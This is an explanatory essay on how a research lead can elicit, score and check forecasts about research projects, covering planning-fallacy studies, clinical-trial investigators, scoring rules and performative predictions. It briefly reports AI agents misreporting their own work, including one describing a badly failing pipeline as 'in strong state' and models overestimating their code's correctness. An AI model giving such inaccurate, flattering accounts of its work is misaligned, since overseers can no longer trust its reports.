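| Base rate | Count how often comparable past projects succeeded | The researcher can't tell this project from an average one |
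| No improvement | Predict that the probe will do exactly as well as the current method | The researcher expects too much of new ideas |
| Informed outsiders | Ask three researchers from nearby fields who have read the same briefing | Specialist knowledge isn't helping |
| AI model without records | Give a current model the project description | Public knowledge is enough |
| AI model with records | Add the group's earlier results | The researcher knows nothing useful beyond those results |
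| Colleagues' average | Average the other answers to the private survey | The lead can rely on the group instead |

The base rate and the two AI forecasts take almost no effort to produce, so there is little reason to leave them out. Outsiders' forecasts take a few hours of other people's time, so a small group could ask outsiders only about the questions that might change a decision. The "no improvement" forecast is useful for predicted numbers but not for yes-or-no questions.

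The lead should collect all these forecasts before results come in. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a past period with a convenient base rate, or to use a newer model whose training data already covers the outcome. The lead should save the model's exact name, its instructions and its answer. All forecasts, including the model's, should be scored by the same rule, because a penalty like the one for changed answers makes the comparison hard to interpret.

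A researcher's judgment can be useful even if it loses to one of the stronger baselines. A group's average forecast is more accurate than the forecasts of nearly all its members, and a researcher who makes different errors from the model can still improve its forecasts. Suppose two predicted events both happen. The model's forecasts were 90% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.185, and the researcher's were 40% and 80%, for a slightly worse score of 0.20. Averaging them gives 65% and 60%, which scores 0.141, better than either. The lead should therefore also check whether adding the researcher's forecasts to the best baseline makes it more accurate.

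## When researchers predict their own projects

The researcher with the probes will mostly forecast their own work. They know more about it than anyone else, which should make their forecasts better. But they badly want the project to succeed, and they can change the result by working harder or giving up.

### Why plans run late

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's confidence that their own project will go as planned even though they know most similar projects have run late. They thought it came from forecasting "from the inside", by working out the steps and imagining their completion. People who forecast from the outside ask how long comparable projects took.

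Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they gave. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as it could. Still, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so the forecasts were good at showing whose thesis would take longest.

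Telling people that their forecasts will be checked doesn't seem to make them less optimistic. In a second study, Buehler and his co-authors told half of the students that the purpose was to test the accuracy of their predictions, and these students were as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but they finished only 37% of them on time. Paying people for accurate predictions may work better. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, earlier experiments show that this reduces the bias, while paying people to finish quickly makes it worse.

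When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% about past projects and 3% about what might go wrong. They also blamed temporary circumstances more for their own past delays than for a friend's. A researcher with a poor track record may therefore learn little from it unless somebody makes them use it.

Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. Students who got no special instructions finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted, and those who first recalled similar assignments finished 1.0 days late. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits, and described how that might happen. They finished only 0.1 days late on average, but their typical error, early or late, was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for students with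 no instructions. Thinking about past projects made the forecasts too long about as often as too short, but no more accurate. Such forecasts would help a lead plan the whole group's year, but wouldn't help them tell which project will be late.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay, recommends predicting how long a project will take by asking how long similar ones took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. For the students, this rule would have been less accurate than their own forecasts. They said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies about 5.7 days for a one-week deadline and 12.7 for a two-week one. They forecast 3.9 and 7.9 days, and actually took 4.3 and 9.1. Most of their past assignments had probably taken more than an hour, and the rule's accuracy depends on how similar the past projects are to the new one.

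Group discussion can make the optimism worse. The Psychologist reports a study in which people who estimated completion times together thought more about their own and their team-mates' abilities, and gave more optimistic dates. This is another reason to collect private estimates before any discussion.

### Investigators forecasting their own clinical trials

The best evidence on how well researchers predict their own projects comes from Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish by its registered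 date.

The last column of the table shows roughly what the investigators would have scored if somebody had subtracted their average optimism from every forecast.

| Prediction | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Investigators' score without shared optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
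| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The investigators did no better than the base rate at predicting whether the treatment would work, and far worse than it on the practical questions. The base rate for the deadline was 27%, taken from several thousand other trials. Although this was twice the true figure here, its error was almost three quarters smaller than the investigators' error.

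The investigators could partly predict which treatments would show a significant benefit. Their forecasts had an AUC of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. The corrected score of 0.22 is consistent with this, though it slightly overstates their skill because the correction comes from the same trials. They were much worse at predicting which trials would recruit enough patients, and they could barely predict which would finish on time. A lead can therefore take a researcher's ranking of ideas fairly seriously but use the base rate to estimate whether they will meet their deadlines.

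About a fifth of the investigators put the chance of a significant benefit at 90% or more. Researchers often design trials with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assumed. A 90% forecast for such a trial makes sense only if the investigator expects the treatment to work better than the design assumes. The researcher with the probes can make the same check by asking how often the planned test would succeed if their theory were exactly right.

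Only one investigator in six replied, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may have wanted to sound confident about their trial, so the forecasts may overstate their private optimism. An audit would have the same problem if researchers thought they would lose their funding for giving a low forecast.

It's also unclear whether owning the project caused the optimism. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurologists in which people who had worked on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Another specialist's forecast may have the same bias, since in the surveys of social scientists, specialists also overestimated the effects of other people's experiments.

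Checking records may correct researchers' predictions better than asking for another opinion. *Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy for treatment*, a report on a melanoma trial, compares how many patients 17 sites expected to recruit with how many they did. Only four sites came within 50%, and sites that had consulted their medical records predicted more accurately than those that relied on memory.

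People who are close to the work but don't lead it may also be worth asking. In *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention*, research nurses predicted whether trials would recruit enough patients and were right 17 times out of 23. Always predicting failure would have been right 16 times. But all ten trials the nurses expected to fail did fail, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the ten were chosen at random. With so few predictions, this is only weak evidence that a lead should ask the engineers as well as the person who had the idea.

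### Whether inside knowledge helps

In October 2026, Kanke's rTaste tested whether AI agents forecast their own experiments better than a reader who knows only the written plan. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code, and searched the literature. Working alone or in teams, they proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, they registered a threshold for some result and the probability that the result would pass it. Another AI agent then tried to carry out every experiment, including those the proposers had ranked last.

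The agents' Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the experiments on the other papers. Kanke gave the same forecasting task to a fresh copy of each model, which saw only the paper and the registered plans. The agents scored 0.006 better than their copies, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a score of 0.179, which was better than the agents' score.

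So the extra reading hardly helped. But a fresh copy has the same general judgment as the original, and the comparison doesn't test whether that judgment is good. Each plan also had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out, so the proposer had already written down much of what it knew. A person who has worked on probes for three years may know a good deal that they don't write in the plan. Kanke had no human forecasters, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with people.

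The results also show how much a score depends on where the forecaster sets the threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required even the cautious end of a confidence interval to pass, and their predicted events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely required this. In one case, four agents or teams proposed much the same experiment, and all four results supported the idea. The three that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, but the one that had set it at 8 failed.

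Across all experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 (lower is better), but most of the gap came from differences in their questions. Astra's events occurred 20% of the time, so always predicting 20% would have scored 0.16. Fable's occurred 55% of the time, so always predicting 55% would have scored 0.25. Astra still beat its baseline by more than Fable did.

The agents ranked their experiments partly by how likely they were to pass. The predicted event occurred for 47% of their first choices and 29% of their last. AI reviewers rated their first choice the most valuable 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment the agents had written down first did about as well. An agent may forecast fairly well and still favor safe experiments over more valuable ones.

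Earlier agents were badly overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then had a separate run of each model estimate whether its finished code was right.

| Model | Average estimate after seeing the code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
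| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

All three models were slightly better at telling future successes from failures before any code existed than afterward, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and his co-authors suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so a simple statistical correction would have helped more.

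*ResearchGym* (2026) describes an AI agent that was trying to improve a learning algorithm and wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its program was earning an average reward of about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. The agent had not compared the two. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that some models became less overconfident after failing and then made better decisions about which tasks to accept, but other models didn't improve.

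These models are now old, and the newer ones in rTaste don't all err in the same direction. Four of the six gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. A lead who uses AI agents should therefore correct each model's predictions based on that model's own record.

### Forecasts that change the result

A forecast can come true because somebody made it. Suppose the researcher gives the probe a 20% chance of working on a second model. The lead reads this and assigns the computing time to another project, so the probe fails. The same forecast could also prevent the failure, if it worried the researcher enough to find and fix the weakness.

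Researchers can also push a result towards their forecast without meaning to, which psychologists call an experimenter expectancy effect. In a 1963 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats but told some that their rats had been bred to run mazes well and others that theirs had been bred to run them badly. The rats described as good maze runners did better. With the probes, the effect could come from how researchers decide when to stop checking. A researcher who predicted 90% may search the test set for mislabelled answers after getting 88% but not after getting 91%.

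The scoring can reward a researcher for failing on purpose. A researcher who predicts a 0% chance of success and then drops the project gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who honestly predicts 60% and does the work expects a worse score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4).

Few researchers would abandon a year's work to improve their prediction score, but they could easily drop a side question, such as whether a probe works on a second model, and nobody may notice.

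*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies how to score software teams' predictions of when a task will be done. If a worker and a manager gain only from accurate dates, they can agree on a late date and work slowly enough to hit it. The paper shows that a scoring rule can prevent this if it rewards accurate predictions and also gives a better score for finishing sooner, whatever the prediction was.

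The same idea works for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the lead subtracts a bonus *B* from the Brier score whenever the project succeeds. A researcher who believes the probability of success is *p* and states *q* then expects:

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) − *Bp*

The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so honesty is still best. With *B* = 1, an honest researcher expects −*p*², which falls, and so improves, as success becomes more likely. The researcher with a 60% chance expects −0.36 from doing the work and 0 from dropping it. But a trivial project that is certain to succeed earns −1, the best possible score, so the total can be used to pay people for effort but doesn't measure their taste. Such payments can also be expensive. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, proved that with *n* forecasters, safe rules can cost about *n* times as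 much as ordinary ones in the worst case.

Even a researcher who works as hard as possible may gain by misreporting their forecast if it affects how much help they get. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the distortion can be in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after taking the forecast's own effect into account.

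Suppose the lead gives more computing time to projects with higher forecasts, so that the true probability of success is 30% plus half of whatever the researcher states. The honest answer is 60%, because 30% plus half of 60% is 60%. If the researcher states *q*, the expected Brier score is:

*q*² − 2*q*(0.3 + 0.5*q*) + 0.3 + 0.5*q* = 0.3 − 0.1*q*

The expected score is lowest when *q* is 1, so the researcher does best by claiming certainty. Doing so raises the true probability to 80% and lowers the expected score from 0.24 to 0.20, but it gives the lead a forecast that is 20 percentage points too high.

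In simulations with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they constructed other scoring rules that make the distortion arbitrarily small, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules are impractical, because the same small error might cost a forecaster millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no scoring rule can remove the distortion in general.

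Reducing each person's influence works better. If the lead acts on the average of ten forecasts and the other nine people honestly say 60%, the researcher's best answer in the example falls from 100% to about 61%. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the lead has allocated the computing time removes this particular incentive, but the lead then can't use them for that decision.

### Outsiders, separate staff and conditional forecasts

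People outside the project can answer the same questions but can't sabotage it. Averaging their predicted completion dates with the researchers' own may also offset some of the researchers' optimism, because observers in the study of student assignments overestimated how long other people would take.

Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, showed that scoring forecasters only against each other removes their incentive to steer a decision-maker towards predictable options. If two equally informed people can both forecast a dull project well, neither gains on the other when the decision-maker picks it. But a researcher who controls the outcome can still gain by making their own forecast come true. If an outsider gives the project a 50% chance of success, and the researcher gives it 0% and then abandons it, the researcher beats the outsider by 0.25.

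An engineer who hasn't seen the forecasts can deal with part of that problem by running the final test on data the researcher has never used, as separate agents did in rTaste. The researcher should still build the probe, because someone else might fail for lack of skill and make a good idea look bad. If the test is only a script and a fixed data set, using a separate engineer adds a few hours.

Researchers can also make a forecast conditional on a set amount of effort. A researcher might give the probe a 60% chance of working on a second model if they spend at least six weeks on it and use 500 hours of computing. If they don't, the judge cancels the question. This removes the reward for predicting 0% and then abandoning the project. But a researcher who sees the work going badly can now cheat by stopping in the fifth week to get a bad forecast cancelled.

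The researcher should therefore also predict how likely the project is to get the promised effort. If that probability is 80%, and the chance of success given that effort is 60%, the chance that the project gets the full effort and succeeds is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Stopping in the fifth week cancels the 60% forecast but adds a squared error of 0.64 to the record for the effort forecast. A researcher could still score well by predicting no effort and making none, but a lead who read that forecast would have no reason to fund the project.

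## Settling predictions when the answer comes late or never

Running the probe on a second model will show whether it works there. But the group is funding the project because it might make AI safer, and it may be decades before anyone knows whether it did.

The answer may also never come. If no AI system ever causes a disaster by deceiving people, the probes may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. The group can't compare the year with one spent on a rival approach it never tried. And if a disaster happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for answers that nobody can check, and explains that people who can collect a reward only if there is no catastrophe do best by giving catastrophe a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

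A research lead therefore has to score predictions against a substitute for a project's eventual value. The main options are early signs of success, a panel's later opinion, and agreement with other forecasters.

### Citations and other early signs

Citations are the most common measure of a paper's influence, and there are enough of them to train a model on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, started with 2.1 million papers and made 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had been cited much more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

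The table shows the results for their strongest model, which they built from an openly available model called Qwen3-30B.

| What the model had to predict | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper has more citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The same, for papers published after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Which paper got higher scores from conference reviewers | 76.8% | 88.5% |
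| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. With 1,000 pairs, the one-point difference could easily be chance.

It isn't clear that the trained model has learned to recognise good research. Citations, reviewers' scores and online attention all reflect how other people received a paper, so a model that predicts all three may only be predicting what researchers like to read. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to get, so a widely cited paper counts as high-impact even if it is wrong. They acknowledge that citations are imperfect and can miss work whose influence comes late. Their model is also given the abstracts of finished papers, which often include the results, while the lead has only a plan for the probes.

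Researchers on the project that divided taste into a strategic and a tactical part tested something closer to judging a plan. They took 38 papers on reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good outputs) and ranked them by how fast each gained citations in its first 15 months. They then asked AI models to rank the same papers from a short description of each one's main idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking correlated with the citation ranking at about 0.5. The sample was small and the models are now old, but the difference suggests that much of what predicts citations is in the finished paper and not in the idea.

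Other researchers have trained models on journal decisions. In management research, the best model placed 59% of research pitches in the correct one of four journal tiers, compared with 42% for a majority vote of experts. Journal decisions come sooner than citations, but they depend on what the field already values.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that citations and journal decisions partly measure how visible a paper's authors and their laboratory are. They instead showed models the goal and results of a published project and asked which of two next steps it should take. The project's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Eight models agreed with the authors on 45% to 67.5% of 80 pairs, and ten people in a small pilot did so in 61% of their answers. This method requires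 no waiting, but nobody knows whether the authors' choices were good. Always picking the step whose text was more similar to the rest of the paper would have scored 80%, higher than any of the models, without assessing the value of the research.

Adoption is probably a better early sign for safety research, because a monitoring method can't prevent anything if nobody uses it. But a company may like a probe because it is cheap and rarely raises an alarm, even if alarms are rare because the probe misses most deception. Replication shows that a finding is real, which most useful research needs to be, but many real findings aren't useful.

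### How much an indirect measure loses

Suppose a researcher's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with citations, and citations have a correlation of 0.3 with a project's eventual value. If nothing else links the predictions to value, their correlation with it is:

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The loss is large in practice. Suppose a lead funds the 10% of projects with the highest predictions, and predictions, citations and value all follow bell curves. The chosen projects' predictions are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.15 between predictions and value, the projects' value is on average only 0.15 × 1.75, or about 0.26, standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation were 0.5, the figure would be about 0.88.

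A researcher who predicted citations perfectly would raise the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.3, so the lead may gain more by finding a better indicator than a better forecaster.

The figure of 0.15 also depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else links predictions to value. The researcher may notice valuable things that citations miss, or may just be good at spotting fashions. Without the assumption, correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 are compatible with any correlation between predictions and value in this range:

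0.15 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.83

That is anything from −0.68 to 0.98, so someone with a good record of predicting citations could have excellent or terrible taste. The lead can't look up the 0.3 either, because measuring it would require knowing the eventual value of many projects.

### Asking a panel later

A panel can consider things that citation counts don't measure, such as whether a failed project kept three other groups from trying the same failed approach. The lead's list therefore includes the question of whether three named researchers will say, in four years, that the year on probes was well spent.

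The panel's answer is only worth predicting if its members would mostly agree. In the TASTE study, two safety researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% afterwards when the judgment came with strong confidence. A simple calculation shows what such figures could mean for scoring. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability *a*, and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability:

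*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to each judge being right 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8), since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With a single judge, a forecaster who always knew the better proposal would be marked wrong one time in five. A majority of three judges would be right about 90% of the time. With agreement of 53%, each judge would be right only 62% of the time and a majority of three only 68%, which is too unreliable for scoring individual predictions.

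These figures are optimistic if the judges share mistakes. Three researchers who all learned from the same people might agree on nearly everything and still be wrong.

Strong confidence was also rare in TASTE. Only 65 of 353 comparisons had it after discussion, and few of those were between proposals with a large gap in score. To get a larger set of clear cases, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different research questions. They kept pairs with strong confidence and a large gap, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree on these 77% of the time. A panel that settled only such clear cases would be more reliable, but it would leave most of the lead's questions unanswered.

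AI models can't yet replace the panel. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August 2026, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some of them, but the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

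Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed, which helps to show what a later panel could do better.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Yes, if somebody has tried the technique by then |
| Different weights for importance, novelty and chance of success | 21% | No |
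| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | No, but discussion would |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Perhaps, but discussion would |
| Confusing text, or doubt about how well the proposal answered the question | 11% | Partly, since the panel would see finished work |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

Judges asked "Was the year well spent?" may each give different weight to what the project achieved. The lead can leave much less room for disagreement by choosing a narrower question in advance, such as "Did the project change what at least two other groups worked on?", though this omits some of what makes research valuable. The judges shouldn't see the original forecasts, because a confident prediction from a respected colleague could influence their answer.

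A careful panel review is expensive, but the lead doesn't need one for every project. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if a forecast has only some chance of being scored. The lead could collect predictions about every project and, four years later, draw one in five at random for review. This saves money but gives each researcher a much shorter track record.

LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post their work, already has a larger and cheaper kind of panel. Its members vote each year on the best posts from an earlier year, and people can bet on which posts will do well. The vote settles many predictions publicly on a known date, but it only measures what members think of a post. Bettors can also vote, and a high market price may draw attention to a post and win it more votes.

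### Paying forecasters for agreement

Some schemes pay people without waiting for the correct answer, based on how their answers compare with other people's. The difficulty is doing this without encouraging everyone to repeat the common view. Lehmann gives the example of two people who look at a picture of an Iberian lynx and earn money if they write the same label. Someone who recognises the species has an incentive to write just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the full name.

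Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Apart from a separate reward for predicting other people's answers well, the score for an answer is:

ln(share of people who gave the answer / share the group predicted)

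The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of a large group say that the year on probes was well spent, and everyone had predicted 25%. Those who said yes score ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because more people gave it than anyone predicted.

Honest answers should score best because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who admires the project expects more admirers than the rest of the group does, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts.

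The argument assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs before getting their own information, and the original version needs many respondents. People can also earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer as by telling the truth. Lehmann describes a test of a related scheme, in which online workers played a simple game over many rounds. Workers paid under the scheme soon coordinated on untrue reports that paid better, while workers paid a flat fee were more honest.

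Most experiments on the truth serum tell people that they will earn the most by being honest, without explaining the scoring. This seems to work. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people who would not have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those told that honesty paid said 47%, and those who really had to donate gave 44%. But these people already knew the truth about themselves, whereas a researcher can report an honest opinion about probes and still be wrong.

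*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to predict its forecast is to do the same.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten questions that soon had answers, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a panel of proven forecasters, and a third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

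The experiment was an easier test than the lead's problem. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records, rather than working as two equal teams predicting each other. Those forecasters were themselves competing to match the real outcomes. A group of alignment researchers has no such panel to forecast the value of probes.

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method can fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, ignore private information, be lazy, or collude with a friend on the other side. For research taste, the most serious of these is ignoring private information. Their solution is to use big teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But an alignment group might manage only a team of five, and the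 chance that all five miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even if one person finds the fact, the team's median may not move.

Suppose the researcher has noticed something that makes them give the probes a 20% chance of proving worthwhile, but expects the other team's median to be 70%. If the payment shrinks by the squared gap between the researcher's answer and that median, the researcher expects to lose (0.2 − 0.7)², or 0.25, by answering honestly and nothing by repeating the common view. The scheme therefore penalizes the kind of judgment the lead is trying to find, even if the researcher is right.

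Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to reduce this problem by letting later forecasters learn from earlier ones. People forecast one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If the previous forecast was *p*, a person says *q* and the final forecast is *r*, they earn an amount proportional to:

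*r* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

A researcher who moves the forecast for the probes from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group can't make money by agreeing from the start.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. They assume that people are fully rational, start with the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent of other people's once the truth is given. The last assumption is doubtful in alignment research, where many people have read the same papers and learned from the same mentors. If a flawed paper has misled most of them, the final forecast will probably contain the same mistake, and the market will pay people for moving their forecasts towards that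 mistake.

All three schemes can reward a shared error, because they never compare the group's view with anything outside the group. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend such schemes for science, policy or business. They may help a lead get people to think carefully about a question nobody can settle, but the payments shouldn't count towards anyone's track record.

### Forecasts that people could check decades later

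A few researchers have waited years to score forecasts against the outcomes. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast whether various borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

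| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did much better than other forecasters, mainly because they were better at identifying which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They also beat forecasts based on the actual rate of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors on that topic grew about 2.5 times as fast over time. So expertise can remain useful for decades, but a lead can't assume that it will in any particular field.

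The evidence is thin. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 in total counted as nuclear specialists. Just three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI research changes much faster than those topics.

The lead can check long-range forecasts for consistency without knowing the outcome. If an event has a constant, independent probability *f* each year, its probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A researcher who puts the yearly chance that some AI company will first adopt the probes at 10% should give about 65% over ten years. If they say 15%, either they expect the yearly chance to fall sharply or they have made a mistake. The lead can ask which it is straight away, though consistent forecasts can still be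 wrong.

Long-range questions also need more careful wording than short-range ones, because the people who wrote them may not be around to explain what they meant. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction didn't specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

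More recent evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which in 2022 collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones.

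Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. A strong general forecasting record therefore did not prevent a large mistake about AI, though specialist knowledge helped somewhat.

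The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust. But accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw by 2100, so relying on the more accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions, but this can't be checked yet because nobody knows who is right about 2100.

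The lead could face the same problem if two researchers predict experiments equally well but disagree about whether probes will matter in ten years. Their scores would give the lead no reason to prefer either view. The tournament's next batch of questions will have answers in 2030. Those answers may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the more distant future.

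## Scoring a record and separating skill from luck

Suppose the judge has settled fifteen predictions about the probes. The researcher's Brier score is 0.15, and colleagues who answered the same questions averaged 0.20. The lead wants to know whether the researcher has better judgment or was lucky. Fifteen questions are too few to tell, but the lead can calculate how many would be enough.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

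The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A researcher who gave an event a 70% chance scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if it happens and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0. Like the Brier score, the log score is a proper scoring rule.

The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% and 100%. Suppose one idea has a 50% chance of working and the researcher says 54%, while another has a 1% chance and the researcher says 5%. Both errors are four percentage points, so each worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0016. The expected log score worsens by 0.003 for the first idea and 0.025 for the second. The log score suits a lead who is looking for long shots, since an idea with a 5% chance deserves much more attention than one with a 1% chance.

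The log score also penalises overconfidence more than caution, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. If an event has a 90% chance, saying 95% instead of 90% worsens the expected log score about twice as much as saying 85%, whereas the expected Brier score is the same for both errors.

Under the log score, one mistake can ruin a record. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at the University of York. When the department switched from Brier to log scores, some players gambled everything on the last matches and finished on minus infinity.

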